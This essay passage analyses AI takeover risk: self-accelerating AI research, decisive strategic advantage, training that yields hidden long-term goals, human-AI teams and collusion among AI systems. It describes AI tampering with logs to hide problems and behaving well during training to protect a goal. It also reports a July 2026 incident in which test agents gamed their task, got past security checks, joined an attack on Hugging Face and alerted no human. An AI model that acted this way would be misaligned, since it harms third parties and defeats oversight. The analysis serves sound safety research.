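where *k* is a constant and *E* is an elasticity. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Here *E* tells how much the yearly amount of improvement increases when *A* rises by 1%, while the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stay the same.

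If *E* is below 1, growth slows as the technology advances. With an *E* of 0.5, for example, the growth rate halves each time *A* quadruples. If *E* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If *E* is above 1, the growth rate rises, and with an *E* of 1.5 it doubles each time *A* quadruples. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, since it needs no additional people or chips.

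*E* has two parts:

*E* = effect of past progress on new progress + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of efficiency on AI ability).

The first part existed before AI could do any research. The second is the new loop, which is a product of two links, so it is weak if either link is weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the first part is 0.4 and the two links are 0.8 and 0.5. *E* is then 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and progress slows down even though AI is helping. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.8 rises to 1.4, *E* becomes 1.1 and progress accelerates.

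Even if AI took over all of AI research, *E* in the formula could still be below 1, so an intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

### The case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that growth in machine intelligence is likely to slow down, partly because good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a process can move only as fast as its slowest essential part, and that energy and physics limit hardware. He also notes that large increases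 in computing have often produced much smaller gains in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear growth in playing strength.

The history of chips can also support the opposite conclusion. Density kept doubling because the industry kept adding researchers, and AI might add them far faster than universities can. Thorstad's evidence shows that the first part of *E* is well below 1, which Cunningham and colleagues confirm for industries from agriculture to semiconductors, but it doesn't show how strong the new loop will be.

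That loop has its own bottlenecks. AI agents may lack the judgement to choose good research questions, in which case progress would still depend on humans. Laboratories use much of their computing power to test ideas, and having more ideas doesn't provide more machines to test them on. Training data or computing power for new training runs could also run short. *E* might therefore rise above 1 for a while and then fall back, producing a spurt of progress instead of an explosion.

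### Measurements from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also try to estimate the threshold for self-sustaining progress. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. On their estimate, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, a 9% gain multiplies productivity by about 2.4, and a 15% gain by about 4. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is probably not under way, but the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule it out in the near future.

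The 9% depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those reports differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes a claim that Anthropic's model Mythos had made the company's staff four times as productive. Its own low-confidence guess is that AI makes their work about 1.55 times as fast. If the index had risen by 15 points over the same period, a fourfold gain would be about 10% per point, and a 1.55-fold gain would be about 3%.

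Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large pieces under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

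The share is rising very fast, but it does not measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% took no time at all and everything else stayed the same, the whole would take 74% as long as before, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If AI reduced 90% of the work to no time, research could go ten times as fast, limited by the remaining 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already met this problem, because Claude produced code so quickly that human review became the constraint. The company could remove that constraint by letting AI review the code as well, but it would give up some human control.

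Experts have not settled the matter either. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a workshop that the Georgetown University research centre held in July 2025. Some specialists thought a dramatic acceleration was possible and extremely dangerous, while others saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. The 2026 figures do not yet establish the first view, but they are hard to reconcile with the second, because older tools did not carry out most of a research task from a general instruction.

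### Whether a slow takeoff still produces a winner

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could get far ahead even if AI improves gradually, which might let many companies and states improve together. He assumed for the sake of argument that the AI transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

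He begins by noting that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He thinks Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. He reasons that if a 30-year lead was decisive in the industrial era, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times as fast. The German example is weaker than it looks, because a Germany transported to 1910 would have lost the foreign trade and supplies its army relied on.

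A project could build up such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everything that others published while keeping its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected secrets to last long enough, because spies and leakers would not work 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

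He imagined the leader's advantage shrinking to six months and still being worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. But if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, six months is worth only 5 to 50 years. Six months would be worth 30 years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious error and wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project is 30 ideas ahead of its rivals, and each of them finds 10 ideas a year. They need three years to catch up. If everyone's pace then rises to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 300 secret ideas. When most progress is public, rivals speed up almost as much as the leader does, and the leader's advantage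 in time shrinks automatically.

Kokotajlo still believes that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common today. A company might also keep its lead if it did a large part of the important research itself, and he guesses 30% at the start would be enough. It could gain control of a powerful state from within, without defeating it in war, through lobbying and political campaigns that its AI made more effective. He thinks a decisive lead is probably more likely in an AI transition than in earlier ones, since secrets may leak no faster than before. But the correction removes his reason for expecting a modest lead to last by itself.

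### Delay and the moving threshold

Some of Grace's critics accept many of these doubts but think they hardly affect the conclusion. They reply that her doubts mainly concern AI that is only somewhat superhuman, and that developers will not stop there. People want AI to do very hard things, such as preventing all diseases, and competition makes easier tasks harder. If one party uses AI to win elections, the other party needs AI that can beat it. Eventually, people will want AI to do tasks harder than overpowering humanity, and some system will be able to do both. On this view, if the first superhuman systems are too weak to overpower humanity, the danger will only come later.

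Developers would presumably hold back a system they knew would cause a catastrophe, but the critics answer that developers may not know. Safety methods could work well up to a certain level of ability and then suddenly fail, or conditions could get worse so gradually that nobody notices in time.

This reply is strong if the rest of the world doesn't change while AI improves. A capable enough AI could surely have taken over the world of 2022. But the ability an AI needs to take over will rise, because people will learn from weaker systems how to control stronger ones and may have other AI to help them. For comparison, Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men, and a much smaller force with modern weapons could probably have done the same. If weapons improved only for the attacker, a single soldier could eventually conquer the world. Today, no soldier can take over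 even a small city alone, because everyone else has modern weapons and organizations too.

Suppose that AI would need to be 100 times as capable as it is now to take over, and that its capability grows by 50% a year. If human defences stayed the same, AI would reach that level in about 11 years. If better defences raised the required level by 20% a year, it would take about 21 years. If they raised it by 50% a year, AI would never reach it. The units are arbitrary, but the example shows that the critics' conclusion requires AI to improve faster than the defences against it.

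People could keep the total risk of a takeover low without ever reaching perfect safety. If the chance of a takeover were 2% in the first decade and halved in every later one, the total would stay below 4% forever. A delay therefore does more than postpone a takeover if people use the time to make each later period safer.

The critics expect AI to improve faster than people can adapt, because human adaptation is slow and probably has limits. Even people who doubt that AI will far surpass human ability within six months worry that several years of visible progress might not give governments enough time to respond. If *E* rises above 1, AI will improve itself faster each year without additional chips or researchers, while laws and security systems may take as long to change as they do now.

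## Humans equipped with AI tools as the opponent

Human defences may improve largely because people will use AI themselves. Grace therefore calls "human level capability" a moving target. To judge whether an agentic AI would outdo people, she compares it with people who have the best tools of the day, including AI tools. She gives the example of art programs that generate pictures from written descriptions, which had just become popular when she wrote in August 2022. An AI agent that made art would have worked much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who used one of these programs.

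If every new AI ability also reaches people as a tool, AI agents may never gain an overwhelming lead at important tasks. Grace argues that a smaller gap would put less pressure on people to hand over power, though she does not claim that people would stay ahead. They would lose control more slowly and could more easily prevent the loss altogether, for example by subsidizing human involvement in the economy.

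### What an agent gains over a person with a tool

Grace sees three advantages that an agent might keep over humans with AI tools. First, there may be no tool with the same abilities, for instance because developers cannot train such a capable system without it becoming an agent. Second, an agent can fit every step to the final goal, whereas a tool that handles one part of a large job has no information about what that part is for. Third, using one's own mental abilities takes less effort than operating a tool, so someone who is quick at mental arithmetic will do calculations more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

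She is unsure how much it matters that a tool may be unavailable or lack information about the goal. She thinks the difference in effort matters mostly for brief, fast and unimportant tasks. Mental arithmetic may save a person money on groceries, but it hardly helps with a large financial decision, because anyone will use a calculator for that. The gap between agents and people with tools could therefore be small for large, important tasks.

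A calculation supports her distinction. Suppose an agent and a person use equally good AI, which needs *t* hours for a task, and the person spends another *r* hours giving instructions and checking the result. The person then takes (*t* + *r*)/*t* times as long as the agent. If *r* is two hours, the person takes only 0.2% longer on a task that takes the AI 1,000 hours, but three times as long on a one-hour task and 21 times as long on a six-minute task.

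By the same calculation, the gap can grow even if both sides always have the same AI, because better AI shortens *t* while a person reads and checks at the same speed as before. If AI could do a year's research in an hour, the only slow tasks left would be those that involve building things, running experiments or waiting for other people. Grace herself expects agents to have a substantial advantage in rapidly changing strategic situations, and an attempt to seize control might well be such a situation.

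She suggests that tool AI might do most of the work on large one-off tasks such as advanced science. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a partial example, since Alpöge guided Claude's work on it.

### A firm led by a person and a firm run by AI

Barak and Edelman base their whole argument on the premise that a hostile AI would have to overpower the people of its own time, who would have powerful AI with short-term goals to help them. They think that even if a powerful AI with long-term goals exists, people would lose control only if a stronger hypothesis were also true: "In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful." They mean that AI with long-term goals would be so much more useful than other AI that any country or company without it would be at a severe disadvantage.

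In one thought experiment, two firms compete. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and AI advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. Since both firms have AI engineers, the AI-run firm needs better strategy to win.

In the human-led firm, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something the executive can understand and measure. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The executive decides, then looks at the results. An AI chief executive could instead follow a long-term strategy that nobody can summarize. Similarly, a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. The firm's owners would have to follow such a strategy blindly and would benefit only if they kept to it.

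Barak and Edelman doubt that the AI-run firm would have much of an advantage, mainly because they expect elaborate strategies to gain little in an unpredictable world. They also doubt that a board would trust an AI so completely. It is also usually easier to check an answer than to find it. Humanity took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can learn it. An AI might likewise be able to explain even a very clever plan to the people who have to approve it.

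They also expect short-term AI to be easier to train. If a system gets its reward only after a long series of actions, any of which may lead to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk at each step, it gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time. This obstacle has proved smaller than it looked in 2022, at least in programming and mathematics. Developers now start with a language model that already avoids most dead ends, then reward it for solving long problems whose answers a program can check.

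Competition could push nearly every firm to adopt long-term AI even if its advantage were modest, about equal to having 50% more computing power. An AI might also end up running a firm whose board distrusts it. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of AI alignment, pointed out that an AI could lead a firm from behind a human executive, and that many people would volunteer to be that executive if it brought them wealth and status.

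### Advanced AI as a collection of services

Eric Drexler had already described how people could have extremely capable AI without putting a single agent in charge. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticized the habit of picturing advanced AI as a mind that pursues its own goals. He set out the alternative in the slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). Research and development produces AI systems, which perform tasks for people. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate it. Automated research then produces better AI, which improves the research further, until AI services can do any task that people want automated. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to develop a service for each new task, and no single system has to be able to do everything.

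According to an entry on the Alignment Forum (2020), a discussion site for AI safety researchers, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. It can still be superhuman. A superhuman translator, for example, would need a detailed understanding of history, science and engineering, but would stop once it had translated the text. Drexler also allows for agents. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* entry, he calls them "a class of service-providing products" and denies that progress depends on them.

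The spread of AI agents by 2026 therefore does not refute his proposal. An agent that repairs one fault in a program on a fixed budget is a service in this sense, while an agent told to make as much money as possible is not. Critics object that even if services could do all the work society needs, some people would still have a reason to build the second kind of agent, because it would be worth a great deal to its owner.

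### How training for short tasks could produce long-term goals

Drexler's services and Barak and Edelman's short-term AI both depend on developers being able to train powerful systems that stay within their tasks. Barak and Edelman are fairly optimistic about this because they expect an AI to pursue what its training rewarded. Their example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained to predict the next word of a text. If GPT-3 were trying to maximize its total score over a long text, it could write "blah" over and over, because after about ten repetitions the next "blah" is easy to predict. It does not do this because its training scored each prediction separately.

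Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, agreed with much of their essay but not with this part. He described two ways AI trained on short tasks could still acquire long-term goals.

One route begins with a company that trains an AI to write code. The company could have people read the code and judge the AI's explanation of it, or it could run the code and reward the AI for good results in the first hour. Rewarding results will often work better, especially once the AI knows things that its supervisors do not. But it also rewards the AI for hiding problems, such as by altering logs or faking user reports. If the company discovers this weeks later, it will probably use the incident to train the AI not to do it again. The AI may then learn not to tamper with the evidence, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people will ever discover, which would mean the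 company has accidentally given it a long-term goal.

Christiano adds that this can happen by selection alone. Suppose 5 of 100 systems have long-term goals and behave well for now, while the other 95 tamper whenever it benefits them in the short term. If the company discards 90% of the tamperers in each round, the share of systems with long-term goals rises from 5% to 34% after one round and 84% after two. He guessed "wildly" that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind, soon enough to matter, if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

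Edelman answered that, for this to happen, companies would have to ignore the danger Christiano was describing. Unless AI systems hid the damage almost perfectly, people would discover some of it and be alarmed. He compared a misaligned AI to a dishonest employee or shoddy accounting. Both cost companies money, so companies take expensive steps to avoid them. Another participant thought overuse of antibiotics was a better comparison, because each company would retrain its AI until the visible problem disappeared, without checking whether the cause had disappeared too. Christiano also expected tampering to cost companies money, but he thought they could often stop it quickly with more training, which gives them little reason to look for a deeper solution.

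Developers may be able to partly avoid the trade-off. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a training method called MONA, which rewards an AI for each step separately, so the AI does not gain from steps that only make later results look good. The reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. In their tests, MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, even where the overseer could not detect it. The tests used small environments, including tasks of only two steps, and do not show how much performance a company would lose by using the method on large projects.

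In Christiano's other route, which can occur even without mistakes in the rewards, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. If the AI understands its situation, it has a reason to perform well so that further training doesn't change the goal. A very wide range of long-term goals would therefore lead to good performance in training, while the only short-term goal that reliably does so is getting a good score. Training might arrive at a long-term goal because there are so many of them. Christiano called this speculative but plausible, and gave it a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that comes soon enough to matter and resists simple fixes.

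Edelman gave three reasons for doubt. First, if an AI has a separate part that represents its goal, developers might be able to penalize long-term goals directly. Second, a system with the right short-term goal can improve through training across many tasks, whereas a system with a hidden aim has to work out how to score well in each one, so training should favour the simpler, short-term goal. Third, nearly every powerful system would have to deceive its developers for Barak and Edelman's hypothesis to be wrong in the way Christiano suggests. Christiano agreed that deception would more likely be inconsistent, but replied that people might still be unable to tell which systems were deceptive, which would make the safe ones of little use to them.

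If the two problems were independent, his figures would imply a 55% chance of at least one. Yet he put the chance of an AI takeover at only 10–20%, so he evidently expected people to cope with these problems in most cases.

### Defining the task in a conflict

People who use short-term AI tools against a hostile AI also have to tell the tools what to do. Kosoy imagined them fighting a cyberwar against an AI with long-term goals. Even if every important step in that war is a short task, it is hard to define exactly what counts as hacking or as preventing it.

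Barak replied that hacking is fairly well defined. Security researchers already catalogue and score software weaknesses, and anyone can test an attack by running it. Kosoy conceded that hacking was an especially bad example for her case but maintained that the problem remains in defence. To prove that a large program is secure, people would first have to specify everything it should and should not do, which would take enormous effort. The proof would also fail if an attacker exploited a fault in hardware it assumed was sound. She also asked how anyone would verify that precautions against a biological attack are foolproof.

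Barak thought defenders could do without proof. He expected a continuing contest in which attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses while defenders use it to find and repair them. But an attacker's AI has a simpler task, because it needs to find only one way in and its success can be verified. Kosoy's objection therefore applies mainly to people defending many things at once, as humanity would be.

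### Human-computer chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people competing with the help of AI tools. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov beat Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. A month later they played a match of "advanced chess", in which both could consult a computer, and drew 3–3. The tools had removed most of the stronger player's advantage, as one would expect from Grace's argument.

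In 2005, two American amateurs using three computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Barak and Edelman report that human-computer teams consistently beat programs playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. So people remained useful for years after the best program overtook the best human player.

Humans paired with chess programs no longer have an advantage over the programs alone. Barak and Edelman know of no major tournament in advanced chess, where humans play with a program's help, since DeepMind released AlphaZero and chess programs became much stronger, presumably because the human on each team would add nothing. A person can improve on a program only by rejecting its move and choosing a better one. If a good correction gains as much as a bad one loses, the person has to be right in more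 than half of all disagreements. Strong players could manage this with early programs, which often misjudged long-term plans, but they can't with today's programs, so their best policy is to play whatever the program recommends.

A person who copies a chess program's moves plays exactly as well as the program, so people with tools need never fall behind in strength. But they keep up by letting the program decide. This is harmless in chess, where nobody worries about a program's aims. With an AI whose goals are uncertain, people would have to choose between trusting it and performing worse.

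Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, and they already expect AI to excel at such goals. Chess is therefore evidence against the hope that people will always have something to add, but it does not directly challenge Barak and Edelman's claim about long-term strategy.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have since tested human-AI teams on many other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, most of them with AI from before the spread of chatbots. On average, the teams did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores). But they did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls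 the first result "augmentation" and uses "synergy" for a team that beats both the person alone and the AI alone, which these teams did not do on average.

The average includes both gains from combining people with AI on tasks where the people were better and losses on tasks where the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are better at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI's advice. If so, AI progress will leave fewer tasks on which people improve the result, as it did in chess.

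In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis with generative AI, which produces text or images. They gathered 1,955 measurements from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

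If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.53 means the average team did better than about 70% of people working alone. A *g* of −0.35 means the average team scored below about 64% of the better partner's solo results. This loss seems larger than in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

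For Grace and for Barak and Edelman, the size of the loss matters as much as its direction. Keeping a person involved lowers performance by a third of a standard deviation, which is modest and far short of the complete dominance that Barak and Edelman's hypothesis requires. But experiments like these rarely resemble the large, slow tasks that Grace had in mind, and the loss could grow as AI improves.

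Better organization might help human–AI teams perform better. In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this does not establish the cause. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the earlier data, suggests that teams also benefit when people learn how their decisions turned out and when the AI explains its advice. A chief executive may wait years to learn how a decision turned out, and people in a conflict with AI might find out too late to use what they learned.

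### Human review of AI-written software

Software companies now provide evidence from long projects with many people. Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed, and the company gave them unlimited use of AI tools.

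In April 2026, ten months later, output per developer was nearly twice its earlier level. It rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with experience. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle, and within months automated reviewers covered more of the changes than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain, and He and colleagues regard the results from this unusually favourable company as an upper bound.

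Reviewers elsewhere describe a similar change. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and received 2,590 survey responses. 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. This resembles the division of labour in Barak and Edelman's human-led firm, where people judge the purpose of the work and AI handles the details. But developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty in keeping up. They found it more helpful when their organization gave reviewing more support, or when authors and tools did more of the checking before a change reached the reviewer.

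Some companies are close to being run by AI, at least in programming. Newman and colleagues report that OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built "factories" in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The operating-system project Debian instead requires a person to review every change, partly for security and partly so that somebody is responsible.

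The company that He and colleagues studied had no obvious reason to slow down, because developers did not have to undo or repair a larger share of the changes as human review decreased. Those rates would reveal ordinary mistakes, but not the kind of tampering that Christiano described, in which an AI has learned to avoid doing anything people would later notice.

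## Whether other AI systems would side with humans

People who use AI to find security flaws or check other AIs' work are counting on it to keep working for them in a conflict with a hostile system. If it colludes with that system instead, they lose these tools to their opponent.

Ben Garfinkel questioned the idea that a hostile AI would have no rivals of similar ability. In his 2018 talk and his podcast interview released in 2020, he criticized a common picture in which one extremely capable AI suddenly emerges into a world otherwise much like today's. If AI instead improves gradually and in many places, many other systems will be nearly as capable as the first one able to do enormous harm. People will also have seen milder versions of its failures in earlier systems and had time to work on them.

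The existence of many capable AI systems doesn't determine whether they would side with humans. They could help humans without caring about them. A security system that blocks an intruder helps its owner by working as designed, and an AI with its own aims might resist a rival whose victory would leave it with nothing. But these systems could also decide they would gain more by joining the attack on humans.

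### Why a conspiracy of AI systems might fail

Even with modern weapons, a soldier who wants to seize a country has to win over a large part of the army. Most soldiers want to serve their country, and the few who would join a coup have to find one another without giving themselves away. They also have to trust people who are breaking promises by joining. In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB helped lead a coup in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

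AI systems plotting against humans might have difficulty keeping the plot secret. Suppose a plot needs 20 members, and each has a 95% chance of keeping it secret. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reveals it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 members, it falls below 1%.

The historical record of coups is less comforting than the analogy suggests. In *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 open attempts, of which 227, or about half, succeeded. The success rate of all plots must be lower, because the count leaves out those that fell apart before anyone acted.

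### Why copies might find it easier

Human plotters differ in character and loyalties, but a developer can run thousands of copies of one AI. If the plotters in the example above were copies that always made the same choice, the chance of secrecy would stay at 95% however many took part. Copies may also share goals, and can exchange long messages far faster than people can.

The same similarity could also protect people. If one copy is inclined to report a plot, the others probably are too, and the plot never begins. Developers also have powers over AI that no government has over its officers. They can record a system's messages, run it thousands of times in the same situation, and invite it to join a fake plot. The AI can't easily tell whether the plot is real.

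Copies of an AI system do not necessarily have the same goal. They share one if each is trying to make the world contain more of something. But if each is trying to get a high score on its own task, their interests are separate, and they will cooperate only when each benefits.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), an early experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, tested whether copies of a model learn to cooperate. Groups of agents played a game in which each could give up some of its resources so that another would receive twice as much. The agents could see how generous their partners had been, and the more successful ones passed their strategies on to the next generation. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative, while groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. Being copies of the same model was therefore not enough to make agents cooperate.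 Both models are now old, and the game did not test whether they would side with humans, because no humans were involved.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case of cooperation between AI systems happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a hacking test to tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

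METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR, which tests AI systems, worked with Redwood Research and had records of the actions and reasoning of about 1,300 agents. Roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

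Some of the other 500 agents had finished their runs before the attack started, so not all of them refused. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% quickly joined in, so at most about 50 stayed out. METR describes one clear refusal, by an agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another agent avoided actions that could have damaged Hugging Face's machines but continued to take part. The absence of tens of thousands of other agents from the board is not evidence that they refused, because many of them may never have found it.

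No agent alerted a human, and METR's search found only three to six that considered doing so. Some of these thought reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. If the agents had decided independently, the lack of reports would suggest that each had less than about a 0.25% chance of reporting. At that rate, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 1,200 agents would report. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, so one shared habit could explain nearly all of the failures to report.

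The remaining 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to the public. METR's main set of records covers 1,074 agents of the research model and 122 of Sol. If the 5% refers to agents, roughly 35 of the Sol agents joined, or three in ten, compared with about six in ten of the research model's agents. The two rates are not fairly comparable, because the groups may have run at different times and for different lengths, but copies of both models did cooperate.

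### What the agents wanted

The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. METR reports that roughly 30–40% of the test's target programs could not be broken into in the required way, which the test's designers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon found one that would have worked, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

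METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
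| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents often planned how to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive humans. They were therefore not staging a revolt and shared no hostility to people, but this is only partly reassuring. Hundreds of them still joined a serious attack merely because each thought it might help with a test.

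Self-interest does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Others acted as recruiters, looking for agents that were near the end of their runs and pressing them to volunteer. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but after others urged it on, it concluded that the sacrifice was rational. It already believed that the scorer would disqualify it, so it thought it had little to lose. METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

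### How well they coordinated and what stopped them

The agents divided up the work within days. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. The agents also agreed on ways to claim a task, call a halt and veto a proposal.

This system often broke down. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then took silence as consent. Others overwrote one another's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so that others could verify the sender, but at least one agent appears to have trusted a signature without checking it. By 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. Human organizations often have similar problems, and these failures support the view that coordination is hard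 even for copies. But the agents had started with no plan and no approved way to communicate, and within three days of the first message on the board they were inside another company's systems.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but does not know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Neither a quarrel among the agents nor a defence by other AI ended the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that it found evidence on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible, and then stopped the test.

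OpenAI could have acted sooner. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. The company replaced the affected service in early July after an outage, but the next group of agents set up new boards. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found access material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's systems. AI systems can therefore build on one another's work without running at the same time or agreeing on a plan.

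The incident provides little evidence of how well AI defenders would perform, because OpenAI had turned off many of its usual protections to measure what the models could do. The company says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but METR was not asked to assess those safeguards.

### Whether cooperative AI is safer

It is unclear whether making AI systems more cooperative would make people safer. AI systems that deal honestly with one another and keep agreements could avoid many accidents and conflicts. But these traits would also make it easier for them to unite against humans, because a plot depends on its members keeping their agreements.

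OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, both useful in ordinary work. During part of the training, agents also had access to an earlier message board that the company had not intended to provide. This may have taught the model to look for such boards and to treat requests on them as legitimate. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

The agents' readiness to defer to one another sometimes restrained them. One agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset and first asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the message as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent complied. But hundreds of agents also followed one another into the attack. Cooperation reinforced whatever course the group accepted, so its effect on human safety depended on that course and on whether any human had a say in it.

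### Whether people will employ AI they do not trust

Fewer AI systems will be in a position to collude if people refuse to give them important work. Grace argues that AI has a serious disadvantage as an employee because people don't understand it well enough to know what it values or how it will behave. A slightly misaligned system is worth less because it does the job less well, and even a perfectly aligned one is worth less if nobody can verify its alignment. She observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. People may therefore choose a human with simpler tools over an AI agent that is only a little better.

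Suppose an agent does work worth $120,000 a year, a person with simpler tools does work worth $100,000, and a serious incident with the agent would cost $1 million. If their other costs are equal, the agent is the better choice only if the chance of an incident is below 2% a year. But if outsiders bear nine-tenths of the damage, the employer will accept a risk of up to 20%. In discussing how strongly AI systems will pursue goals, Grace expects companies to build more agentic systems than is good for society because some of the harm falls on others. For example, another company's test did the damage at Hugging Face.

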